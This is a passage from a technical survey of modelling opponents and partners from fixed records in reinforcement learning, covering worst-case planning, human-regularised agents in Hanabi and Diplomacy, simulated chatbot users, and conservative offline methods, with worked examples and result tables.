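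Records of games against skilled opponents may not always be more useful, either. In the runner and football experiments, it made no significant difference whether the target had faced a random player, the simulator's built-in program or itself. Perhaps five games cover so little that the choice of opponent hardly matters.

### What the guarantee is worth

The exact objective guarantees an actual return at least as high as the modelled return. Constrained self-play only approximates that objective, because the artificial opponent may differ somewhat from the target even in recorded states. Wu and colleagues measure this difference by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the target folds 60% of the time and the artificial opponent folds 53%, the divergence is about 0.01.

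Let δ be the largest divergence in any recorded state, R the largest possible return in absolute value and γ the discount factor. They prove that the worst-case return of the strategy falls short of the best achievable one by at most

R × √(2δ) × (1 + 2γδ / (1 − γ)²).

Since all returns lie between −R and R, no strategy can fall short by more than 2R. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's bound is about 0.4R, which is a meaningful limit. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the bound about 28R, which rules nothing out. The pursuit, runner and football experiments all used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

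To bring the bound back to 0.4R at that discount factor, δ would have to be about 0.00055. The artificial opponent would then have to predict a 60% frequency to within about 1.6 percentage points. Estimating that frequency by counting, with a standard error that small, would take around 900 observations of the same state, and five football games will not contain that many. Training doesn't control δ directly either, because δ is the largest error in any state and the cloning penalty limits only the average error over the records.

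The theorem also assumes that training has solved the max-min problem, which reinforcement learning with large networks may not do. It does show that the method approaches the exact objective as the artificial opponent becomes more accurate on the records, but the main support for using the method in games of this length comes from the experiments.

### Real opponents are rarely at their worst

Wu and colleagues concede that planning for the worst may be unnecessary in practice, because real players are not fully rational. If the payoff for a call after Right changes again, to +0.1, Right is worth 0.1 at worst, so the agent, planning for the worst, goes Left and earns 0.2. Right would have earned 0.37 on average against the real opponent, who folds 30% of the time.

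A learned opponent may also play worst in unfamiliar positions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) collects situations in which TiZero, a learned football program, makes obvious mistakes. Its players shoot into their own goal when under no pressure, its ball carrier sprints back and forth for no reason, and three of its defenders fail to stop an opponent who moves slowly past them and scores. An agent that expected perfect defending in such positions would avoid some of its best chances.

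Viano and colleagues designed their Connect4 opponent to exploit this kind of weakness. When the opponent was theoretically losing, it played random inferior moves to push the clone into positions the clone had never visited. As soon as the clone made a mistake, the opponent switched to perfect play.

However, the opponent may be familiar with a state that is missing from the modeller's records. The target in the reactive maze had a winning reply in exactly the situation the records left out. The TiZero failures were found through play involving TiZero itself, and the Connect4 opponent could use a solver to detect the clone's errors. A modeller with only records has no such play to learn from and no solver.

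Results from other fields suggest that a training opponent can be tough without being the worst possible. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) trained programs to defend simulated computer networks. Those that prepared for a worst-case attacker learned worse strategies, while those that trained against attackers that were also learning could handle scripted attackers they had never faced as well. In the bargaining experiments, raising the weight of an uncertainty penalty from 4 to 6 increased the amount players could gain by deviating, from 2.12 to 3.75.

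One compromise is to make the artificial opponent fallible. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) trains an agent against an adversary with adjustable rationality. A standard formula makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λu), where u is the adversary's payoff from that action and λ is its degree of rationality. With λ = 1, the adversary calls 71% of the time when a call gives the agent +0.1, so Right is worth 0.36 and the agent takes it. When a call gives the agent −3, the same adversary calls 98% of the time, so Right is worth −2.9 and the agent still refuses it.

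The formula distinguishes the mild risk from the severe one without any records of Right. But λ is an assumption about the opponent, and a sharper opponent who always called would limit the agent to 0.1 in the milder game, half of what it would get by playing Left. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) proposes another compromise, training many adversaries and maximising the agent's average return against the worst few. Combining either approach with records of a particular opponent would be a natural next test.

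More recent work tries to correct the model itself. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats fitting a simulator as a game. One player looks for the strategy whose predicted return is furthest from its real return, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The fitting therefore concentrates on the errors a best response would exploit, rather than on average accuracy. This method can't fill a gap in an archive, though, because it requires the real return of each strategy it compares with a prediction.

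The agent could also revise its assumptions once play begins. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that a strategy learned from incomplete records should depend on everything the agent has seen since it started playing. *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning* applies a similar idea to opponents. It trains a network on recorded games, and the network then adapts its responses during play to an unknown opponent whose strategy doesn't change. Wu and colleagues suggest training a separate cautious response for each of several opponent types and choosing among them as the real opponent's behaviour becomes clear.

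Worst-case planning fits cooperation least well. It assumes that a partner will refuse to cooperate in any state the records don't contain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that under this assumption an agent can usually do little better than stay within recorded play. A real partner has every reason to help in a new situation, but may not help in the way the agent expects.

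## Does the same failure arise with models of people?

Researchers who build agents for human partners have mostly used the baseline method from the football experiments, a best response to a clone, and trained the clone on human play. Experiments with people are harder to interpret than experiments with poker programs because people learn during the test and bring their own habits. People also expect payment, so researchers collect tens or hundreds of games, while the Alberta group had millions.

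### Two cooks in a kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for 20 points, as many times as they can. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each of five kitchens and divided the recordings in two. They made one clone from the first half for the agent to train with, and a second clone from the other half to stand in for a person in tests.

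They compared the result with self-play. An agent trained by self-play also relies on an opponent model of a sort, because it learns to expect a partner who behaves as it does. That expectation is fairly safe in a zero-sum game, since an opponent who plays worse than expected only loses more. In a cooperative game, a mistake by either partner hurts both. In one kitchen, the self-play agent only ever used the top pot, so it waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one.

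Sixty people then played with the agents. The response to the clone outscored the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over plain self-play was significant (p = 0.01), but not quite (p = 0.06) when the analysis included games in which people had not really tried to cook. The clone also predicted what people did in these games much better than the self-play agents did, so a clone with gaps can still be worth using if the alternative is a worse model.

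Carroll and colleagues nevertheless warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a clone's errors in situations unlike its data. One of their tests shows that a strategy fitted to one clone can fail with another clone of the same group of people. They gave a planning program the first clone as its model and paired it with the second. The two cooks often fell into a loop that lasted for the rest of the game and earned them little or nothing. The planner did well when its model matched its partner. The failure was partly due to the fact that all the players acted without randomness, to save computing time, and so couldn't leave a loop by chance. A loop can also begin in an ordinary state, so the test doesn't show that missing data caused the trouble.

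In two of the kitchens, the clones played much worse than people do, even when paired with themselves, and the response to the clone also did worse there. The clones' poor play is a different problem from a gap in the data, and it also complicates the later experiments.

### Hanabi: a signal only the clone understands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a few tokens to give a hint, telling the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, but a third wrong play ends the game with a score of 0.

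Hints are scarce, so experienced players use them to convey more than their literal content. A hint that a card is red may also mean "play it now". This kind of agreement is called a *convention*, and it works only if both partners share it. Programs that train together can settle on conventions no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

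Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that an agent trained as a best response to a clone can invent conventions too. During training, the agent tries hints that people never give. Suppose people never repeat a hint they have just given. The records then contain no reply to a repeated hint, but the clone still produces one. If the clone happens to play its newest card, the agent can learn to repeat a hint whenever that card is safe to play. This works every time in training, but a person who gets the same hint twice will probably take it for a mistake and may discard the card.

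This is the same failure as in the Right branch of the constructed game, with a further problem. Hu and colleagues note that people who find a partner's moves senseless may abandon their usual play or even quit. So one odd hint can make the clone wrong about what the person does next, even in situations where it had plenty of data.

They trained a clone on 235,000 games from a website and computed a best response to it. They also built a second agent, which a penalty keeps close to human play. Scores are averages with standard errors:

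| Partner | Best response to the clone | Regularised agent |
|---|---|---|
| The human model it trained with | 23.19 ± 0.03 | about 23.0 to 23.3 |
| Experts, up to 20 games each | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| 56 players of mixed skill, one game each | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

The best response earned 2 points less with experts than with its clone, a drop of more than three standard errors, so its modelled return was too high. The regularised agent lost only about 1 point, but the two drops are not quite comparable because its training score came before the researchers added a final search step.

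The evidence that regularisation helped is weaker. With experts, the regularised agent scored 1.02 points more than the plain best response (p = 0.097) and got a perfect score in 32% of its games, compared with 23% (p = 0.058). With the mixed-skill players, the difference was 0.45, well within the margins of error, and the plain best response scored slightly higher with beginners and intermediate players. Both agents averaged more than human experts did with the same strangers (14.54).

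The scoring rule makes small differences in average score hard to interpret. If one more game in twenty ended with a third wrong play, a team that otherwise scored 22 would lose 1.1 points on average, which is more than the difference between the two agents' average scores with experts. A team that occasionally scores zero after a misunderstood signal could have the same average as one that does slightly worse in every game.

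The scores also don't show which situations caused the drop. The experts mostly played on sites other than the one that supplied the data, so the clone may have misjudged their replies to ordinary hints. The regularised agent also differed from the plain one in three ways: it trained with a stronger model of human play, was penalised during training, and searched ahead during the game. Hu and colleagues couldn't run enough games with people to test these differences separately.

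### Diplomacy: reading too much into support

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its place, move, or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so supporting another player's unit is also a way to offer an alliance.

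Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained one agent as an approximate best response to a model that imitates human players, on the assumption that the other six players would act just like that model. They trained two more agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, on the assumption that the other players would look for good moves while staying fairly close to human habits. A fourth agent learned by self-play without human data. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of those squares for all players. Seven equal players would average 14.3%.

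| Agent | Score among other programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the clone | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

Among other programs, the best response was 10 points behind. But five of the eight programs in the pool used the same kind of planning as the Diplodocus agents, so the pool suited those agents. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that a best response to a clone may do particularly well against clones and less well against everyone else. An earlier paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), tested an older best response to a clone in a pool with more imitators. It scored 16.1%, ahead of an equilibrium-seeking program of the same generation at 13.4%.

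Among people, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference between two agents, about 5.7 points. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people, and would have had to play about 400 to cut that error to 2 points. The best response ranked sixth of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them, and their comments suggest how the best response went wrong. One said that it often gave nonsensical support orders, some of which seemed to invite a neighbour to take the agent's own centres. Another described it as trying to signal friendship to every player at once, which sometimes got it attacked. We would expect this behaviour if strange support orders had drawn helpful replies from the clone in training, but the comments don't establish that explanation. The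 second expert also called some of the agent's signals exceptional and ranked it second of the four agents, and the third expert complained of meaningless support orders from Diplodocus-Low too.

### Were the clones simply weak?

A best response to the clone can also do poorly against people because the clone plays badly everywhere. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute their result both to the best response overfitting the clone and to the clone making blunders that people rarely make. An agent that expects such blunders might leave a supply centre undefended because the clone often fails to notice, and this can go wrong against people even in states the data covered.

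Clones of chess and Go players do have this weakness. The strongest of a well-known series of chess clones imitates players rated between 1900 and 1999, but according to Jacob and colleagues it falls hundreds of rating points short of them. Clones of professional Go players have not ranked above the middle of the expert range on game servers. When Jacob and colleagues let such clones search a little way ahead before moving, the chess clone's accuracy in predicting its target players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and accuracy in Go rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

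The accuracy gains were measured on held-out human games, which contain the ordinary positions that people reach against each other. The plain clones were therefore missing something even in familiar positions, presumably the players' habit of thinking ahead. The gain was smallest for the weakest chess players, at 0.2 points, which fits that explanation. Although accuracy rose by only about one point, the searching versions won more than 85% of their games against the plain ones. As in the earlier examples, average accuracy barely reflects the errors that decide games.

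The weakness of the learned model explains the Diplomacy result better than the Hanabi result. Opponents who blunder less than expected will lower an agent's score in a competitive game, but a partner who plays better than expected should raise it in a cooperative one. In Hanabi, however, the agent trained as a best response to the clone scored lower with experts than with the clone. Nor was the clone especially weak for its data. Paired with itself, it averaged 19.72, compared with 15.88 for the people in its records, probably because it always took the most probable action and so avoided individual slips. A mismatch of conventions is a more natural explanation for the drop, though the conventions responsible could as easily have been the experts' own as ones the agent invented.

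Researchers could separate the explanations by recording how people reply to the best response and checking how well the clone predicts those replies. If it predicts well in situations its records contain and poorly in the rest, the cause is missing data. If it predicts poorly in both, more data from unusual situations won't be enough.

### Staying close to an anchor

The regularised agents in both games use a method called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced. It starts from an *anchor policy*, a reference strategy that is usually a clone of human play, and penalises the agent for departing from it. Write π for the agent's strategy, τ for the anchor and w for the weight of the penalty. The agent maximises

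(return of π) − w × KL(π, τ),

where KL is the same divergence that measured the accuracy of the artificial opponents in football. In any one state it equals Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)), summed over the actions a. If Q(a) is the estimated return from action a, the best solution gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/w).

With a very large w, the agent copies the anchor. With a very small one, it takes the action with the highest estimate. A simpler, "greedy" version drops the randomness and always picks the action with the highest value of

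Q(a) + w ln τ(a).

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so an action that people almost never take is worth choosing only if its expected payoff is much higher.

In the game of Stop, Left and Right, suppose a clone of the people in the records gives probabilities of 0.49 for Stop, 0.5 for Left and 0.01 for Right. Nobody in the records chose Right, but a network rarely outputs exactly zero. The greedy agent compares these values:

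| w | Stop | Left | Right | Choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Right | −1.8 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.37 | Right | −1.8 |
| 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.09 | Left | +0.2 |

Right's predicted payoff is 0.4 higher than Left's, and the clone assigns Left 50 times the probability of Right. The agent therefore switches to Left once the weight w exceeds 0.4 / ln 50, which is about 0.10. If the model had predicted that the opponent always folds after Right, the predicted advantage would be 0.8 and the agent would switch at about 0.20. With a weight above 0.20, the agent therefore chooses Left in this game whatever the model predicts about Right.

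Such a weight also makes the agent miss real opportunities. If the opponent really did fold to Right 95% of the time, and the model had learned this from ample evidence, Right would be worth 0.8. An agent with w = 0.2 would still go Left and give up 0.6 per game. The penalty depends on how often people in the agent's position take an action, not on how much is known about the reply. Rare actions usually have fewer recorded replies, but in a large archive even a rare action may have thousands.

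The randomised version protects less well here. With w = 0.2, the agent still goes Right about 10% of the time, and Right's payoff is so low that the agent loses about 0.04 per game on average. Hu and colleagues use the greedy version in Hanabi, where partners have no need to be unpredictable.

In a game of many turns, the penalty has to work during learning as well. *Q-learning* is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the return from taking action a after the history h of events the agent has seen. When the agent receives a reward r and the history grows to h′, it updates the estimate:

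Q(h, a) ← r + γ Q(h′, a′).

In ordinary Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimate after h′. Hu and colleagues choose it instead by

a′ = the action b with the highest Q(h′, b) + w ln τ(h′, b).

The penalty affects which action the agent expects to take next, but Q doesn't include it and remains an estimate of points. Suppose the choice between Left and Right comes at the end of a longer game. Ordinary Q-learning passes Right's imaginary 0.6 back to every earlier move that leads there, so the agent steers towards the choice from the start. The modified update passes back Left's 0.2 instead, if the penalty's weight is large enough.

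The anchor's strength depends on its weight relative to the payoffs. Hu and colleagues set the weight to 0.1 when training their best response, so an action that the clone considers a thousand times less likely than another needs an expected payoff about 0.7 points higher to make up the difference. In Diplomacy, the Diplodocus agents chose their own moves with a weight of 0.0001 after the first turn, which reduces the required advantage to only 0.07 percentage points of score. This is almost no penalty, although the agents also chose from a shortlist of at most 30 likely moves. They used weights of up to 0.1 when predicting other players' moves. Their lead over the best response therefore probably owes more to a better model of people than to a strong anchor on their own moves, which again favours the weak-clone explanation.

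### When the anchor is poor

An anchor copied from weak or timid players can rule out the best recorded choice. Suppose the people in the records stopped in 98 games out of 100, so the clone gives 0.979 to Stop, 0.02 to Left and 0.001 to Right. The greedy agent goes Right if w is below about 0.087 and stops if w is above it. No weight makes it go Left, because any weight heavy enough to put Left ahead of Right also penalizes Left so much that it scores below Stop.

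A designer who knows that the players were timid might lower the weight, but a lower weight also lets the agent act on wild guesses about Right. The same weight has to reflect both how much the designer trusts the players' judgement and how much the designer distrusts the model outside the records.

The anchor is usually a clone trained on the same records as the opponent model, so the probabilities it assigns to the agent's own actions are also unreliable in states outside those records. The penalty helps mainly before that point, by making the agent less likely to leave the recorded states. If a partner's unexpected move leads to an unseen state, staying close to the anchor may produce senseless moves. Hu and colleagues add a search during play partly for this reason, since looking a few moves ahead can expose the worst mistakes, but the search also needs a model of the partner.

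A good anchor takes a lot of data. Hu and colleagues, who had 235,000 games, call this the main limitation of their method. Jacob and colleagues prove that the agent's distance from the anchor shrinks in inverse proportion to the weight on staying close to it, but the usefulness of staying close to human play depends on how good that play is.

### Simulated users

Developers of chatbots and customer-service agents now take the same approach, using language models for both the agent and the user. A *user simulator* is a model that writes the user's half of a conversation. Some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to play the user. Others train a model further on messages from real users, which is behavioural cloning applied to text.

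A simulator can misrepresent people in ordinary conversation, whatever agent it talks to, or only in the conversations that a trained agent brings about. Only the second fault involves unseen states. To tell the two apart, one would compare the simulator with real people in conversations with the agent both before and after its training.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides clear evidence of the first fault. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulators played the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

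The simulators were easier customers than people. They gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people did no better than the best simulator, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the task instructions.

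The gap of up to 14 points is ordinary error rather than the result of a search for the simulators' weaknesses, because the researchers did not train the agent against any simulator. The human figures are also limited, since the participants acted out assigned problems rather than solving real ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied one of these ordinary errors, simulators' habit of stating everything clearly. They hid each sentence of a simulated user's replies from the agent with a probability of 0.4. An agent trained with clear users completed 53.9% of retail tasks with such users and 41.2% with masked ones. Most of this loss evidently came from the missing information itself rather than from dependence on the training simulator, because the same agent before training lost even more, falling from 46.7% to 32.0%. Training with masked users didn't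 help, as two agents trained that way completed 40.2% and 39.2%.

In a small exploratory test, Bao and colleagues also trained agents with two simulators of different sizes. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. If each agent had been steadily learning its simulator's quirks, that advantage should have grown.

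In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one agent with a simulator built from human conversations and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user, then tested both with nine user models that neither had encountered. The first agent scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. So the choice of training simulator affects how well an agent handles unfamiliar user models. The comparison does not show whether GPT-5.5 was a poor simulator from the start or became one as the agent learned, and it included no human users.

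Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test with people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. Other language models judged the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

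| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and by 12 with the others. Then 283 people did writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

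The 20-point gain therefore gave people almost no benefit, at least in writing tasks. This is partly ordinary error, because the role-player imitated people poorly from its first message. When Suh and colleagues gave it real opening messages and had it invent only the later ones, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 59.9% of the time on a benchmark of real conversations, up from 55.4%.

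Another result suggests that errors also build up over a conversation. Suh and colleagues tested the assistant trained with the improved role-player on the fine-tuned simulator, and it fell further behind its rival the longer the conversation lasted. The role-player's tidy replies had not prepared it for harder follow-up messages. Real users often send such messages, so the assistant lacked practice with ordinary behaviour. This gap can arise even if the assistant never finds a state in which the simulator's replies are especially flattering.

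The fine-tuned simulator shows no sign of the second fault. The assistant trained with it scored as well with an unfamiliar simulator (82.8) as with its own (82.5). But the two simulators could share the same wrong guesses, because the researchers built them in the same way from different parts of one collection of conversations. Real people's preferences are better evidence, and they show that a best response to a cloned user can bring a real gain. However, training conversations had at most five turns, so the assistant had little chance to lead its simulated user far from the recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must remain realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training.

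## Do support constraints and conservative estimates solve the problem?

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a strategy from fixed records, without trying anything out. Researchers in this field found the same failure in robotics and other single-agent problems, where a learner picks an unrecorded action because it overestimates how good that action is. Their remedies also apply to play against one fixed opponent.

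Modelling an opponent still differs from modelling a robot's surroundings in two ways. The modeller often knows the game's rules and payoffs, so only the opponent's replies are unknown. The opponent can also lead play into states absent from the data, even when the agent does nothing unusual.

### Keeping to recorded actions

A *support constraint* limits a strategy to actions that appear in the records. In the game of Stop, Left and Right, it rules out Right, so the agent goes Left and earns 0.2 whatever the model predicts about Right.

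A support constraint works differently from a penalty for departing from an anchor policy. In the earlier example of timid players, the clone gave probabilities of 0.979 to Stop, 0.02 to Left and 0.001 to Right, and the agent did not go Left at any weight on the anchor. A rule that excludes every action with a probability below 1% leaves Stop and Left, and the agent then takes the better of the two.

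But the designer has to choose the cut-off. At 3% the rule also excludes Left, and at 0.05% it allows Right again. Counting recorded actions instead of using a clone doesn't avoid the choice. A rule that accepts any recorded action would accept Right after a single lucky fold, as Johanson and Bowling's 1-Step rule did.

The constraint also applies only to the agent's own actions. Suppose the opponent can raise after Left and does so 3% of the time, but never did in the recorded games. When the opponent raises, the agent has to respond in a state where there are no recorded actions to restrict it to.

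### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a softer rule. In this method, a network learns Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s, directly from the recorded rewards, without a separate opponent model. The network has no recorded reward for Right, so it extrapolates and may arrive at +0.6, as the opponent model did.

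To prevent this, the method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q of the actions the learned strategy would choose − average Q of the recorded actions).

Both averages are over recorded states. Training minimizes the total loss, so it lowers the values of actions the agent favours and raises the values of actions people took. For recorded actions these two effects partly cancel, but nothing raises the value of Right, because people never took it.

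Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned strategy is no higher than its true value in any recorded state. The more data there are, the smaller α needs to be. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the records contain every possible action in each recorded state, but here they don't contain Right.

A later formula shows what happens to Right. According to Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the method in effect maximises the return estimated from the records minus a penalty. In a game with one decision, the penalty is

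α × Σ π(a) × [π(a)/β(a) − 1],

where π(a) is the probability of action a under the learned strategy and β(a) is its share of the records. Since β is zero for Right, any chance of going Right makes the penalty infinite. The exact method therefore includes a support constraint.

The penalty also pulls the agent towards the recorded mixture of actions. If people stopped half the time and went Left half the time, an agent with α at 0.05 or below always goes Left. At α = 0.25 it goes Left only 60% of the time and earns 0.12 instead of 0.2. A designer can't avoid this problem by making α tiny, because changing one value in a neural network also changes others, which keeps the penalty on Right finite.

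In single-agent tests, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. On several datasets of human behaviour, it was the only method tested that outperformed a policy trained only to imitate the data.

Two weaknesses matter more in games. First, the penalty doesn't account for known payoffs. If a call after Right had a payoff of +0.3, Right would be a risk-free deviation, but the method would still reject it. Second, as Kumar and colleagues point out, training never evaluates unseen states, although the finished strategy may encounter them in use. An unexpected raise by the opponent would lead to such a state.

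### Penalising disagreement between models

An agent that does use an opponent model can train several, starting each from different random settings, and distrust predictions on which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the general form:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u measures the models' uncertainty and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Below, u is the difference between the highest and lowest value that any model gives Right, and λ is 1. All the models have learned the correct 60% for Left, which is therefore worth 0.2 with no penalty.

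| Predicted folds after Right | Values of Right | Average | Penalty | Adjusted value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 20% | +0.6, −1.0, −2.2 | −0.87 | 2.80 | −3.67 | Left |
| 98%, 95%, 80% | +0.92, +0.80, +0.20 | +0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 | Left |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | Right |

In the first row, averaging the models would have been enough. In the second, all three models overestimate the payoff of going Right, and only the penalty stops the agent. In the third, the models make the same wrong prediction, so the penalty is zero and the agent goes Right and loses 1.8 at any value of λ.

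Shared guesses are a danger because the models usually have the same design and learn from the same records. Rocha and colleagues found ensembles that made confident but wrong predictions far from their data. The more reassuring findings of Kang and colleagues don't help here, because if every network predicts the player's average behaviour in unfamiliar situations, the networks will agree most closely where they have the least data. In this game, their shared guess would keep the agent away from Right, but only because of the payoffs.

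Evidence from single-agent problems is favourable on the whole. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced one such method, found that agents with a disagreement penalty did significantly better than those without one. A penalty based on each model's own estimate of its uncertainty did better still in tasks that took the agent outside its data.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) checks penalties directly by training models on one dataset, then comparing the penalties with the models' actual errors on data collected under different strategies. Someone modelling an opponent could do the same with games in which that opponent faced different rivals. The Alberta group's records of Orange against itself and against Probe would have suited this test well.

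The effect of a penalty also depends on which disagreement between the models it measures. In the earlier variant where Right paid 0.30 on a fold and 0.25 on a call, predictions of 90%, 50% and 20% would differ by up to 70 percentage points, but the expected payoffs would differ by at most 0.035. A penalty on disagreement about replies could keep the agent away from a branch that is safe in every case, while a penalty on disagreement about payoffs would hardly affect that branch.

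Another option is to make the models differ on purpose. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) trained four opponents that gave different weight to future rewards. An agent trained against one opponent earned a lot in training but little in evaluation, while an agent trained against all four did best in evaluation. These opponents learned to beat the agent rather than to imitate anyone, so the result shows that variety helps but not how to get it from clones of one player.

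### Limiting simulated play

Errors also build up over simulated turns. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, which introduced a method called AORPO in 2021, deals with this by using less accurate opponent models for fewer turns. The agent starts from a recorded state and simulates k turns. The difference between its actual and modelled return is then at most

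2R × [kε₀ + (k + 1) Σ εⱼ + γᵏ⁺¹D + γᵏ⁺¹D/(1 − γ)].

Here R is the largest reward in one turn, ε₀ is the error in the learned rules of the game, and εⱼ is the error in the model of opponent j. D measures how far all the players' current strategies have moved from the ones that produced the data. Longer simulations increase the first two terms and reduce the last two.

AORPO uses the model of opponent j for only

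k × (smallest error of any opponent model) / εⱼ

turns, rounded down. With k = 10 and three opponent models whose errors are 2%, 5% and 20%, that means ten turns, four turns and one turn. The part of the bound that comes from opponent models falls from 2.97 to 0.87, before multiplying by 2R.

When a model reaches its limit, the agent asks the real opponent what it would do in the simulated state, and the simulated game continues. In a cooperative navigation task, this took fewer queries than always asking the real players and avoided the drop in performance that came from relying on the models throughout. But someone who has only an archive can't query the real opponent. They could end the simulation early, but would then need to estimate the final position's value, and that estimate has gaps too.

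The rule has no effect in the game of Stop, Left and Right. There is only one opponent, so the model of that opponent is always the most accurate one, and the agent uses it for all k turns however bad it is. Shorter simulations wouldn't help, because the first predicted reply already causes the harm. The bound still holds, but it depends on the model's worst error in any state. That error is 60 percentage points here, while the error measured on the records is zero.

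### Why more players make this harder

With several players, the records can contain every action and still lack most combinations. For example, the records might come from two countries, one where everyone drives on the left and one where everyone drives on the right. Each driver then appears on both sides in the records. But if two drivers each pick a side at random, half of their meetings produce a combination the records never show. With five drivers, the share is 94%. A support constraint applied to each driver separately allows all of these combinations, even though they cause crashes.

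Treating all the players as one and penalising unrecorded combinations of actions has the opposite fault, because the penalty grows exponentially with the number of players. Suppose each player's new strategy always takes an action that appears in half the records. Without α, the formula from Shao and colleagues gives a penalty of 1 for one player and 2ⁿ − 1 for a team of n, or 31 for five players and 1,023 for ten.

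Their alternative, *counterfactual conservative Q-learning*, lowers the value of unrecorded actions for one player at a time while the other players keep to recorded ones. It then takes a weighted average of these penalties across players, so the penalty in this example stays at 1 however many players there are.

They tested both versions on teams of units in the video game StarCraft II, using four kinds of recorded data for each of four battles. These are the win rates, averaged over the four kinds of data:

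| Battle | Counterfactual version | Joint version | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed units against five | 70% | 39% | 48% |
| Three against five | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| Five against six | 53% | 5% | 37% |
| Six against eight | 45% | 3% | 35% |

The counterfactual version beat the joint one in all 16 combinations of battle and data. On average, a team with the joint version's level of caution also did worse in every battle than one that cloned the recorded players. In a separate task where players had to space themselves evenly along a line, the joint version's results fell sharply as the number of players grew, while the counterfactual version's stayed about the same. Training players together can still be useful. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) found that jointly trained drones needed less recorded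 data than drones trained separately.

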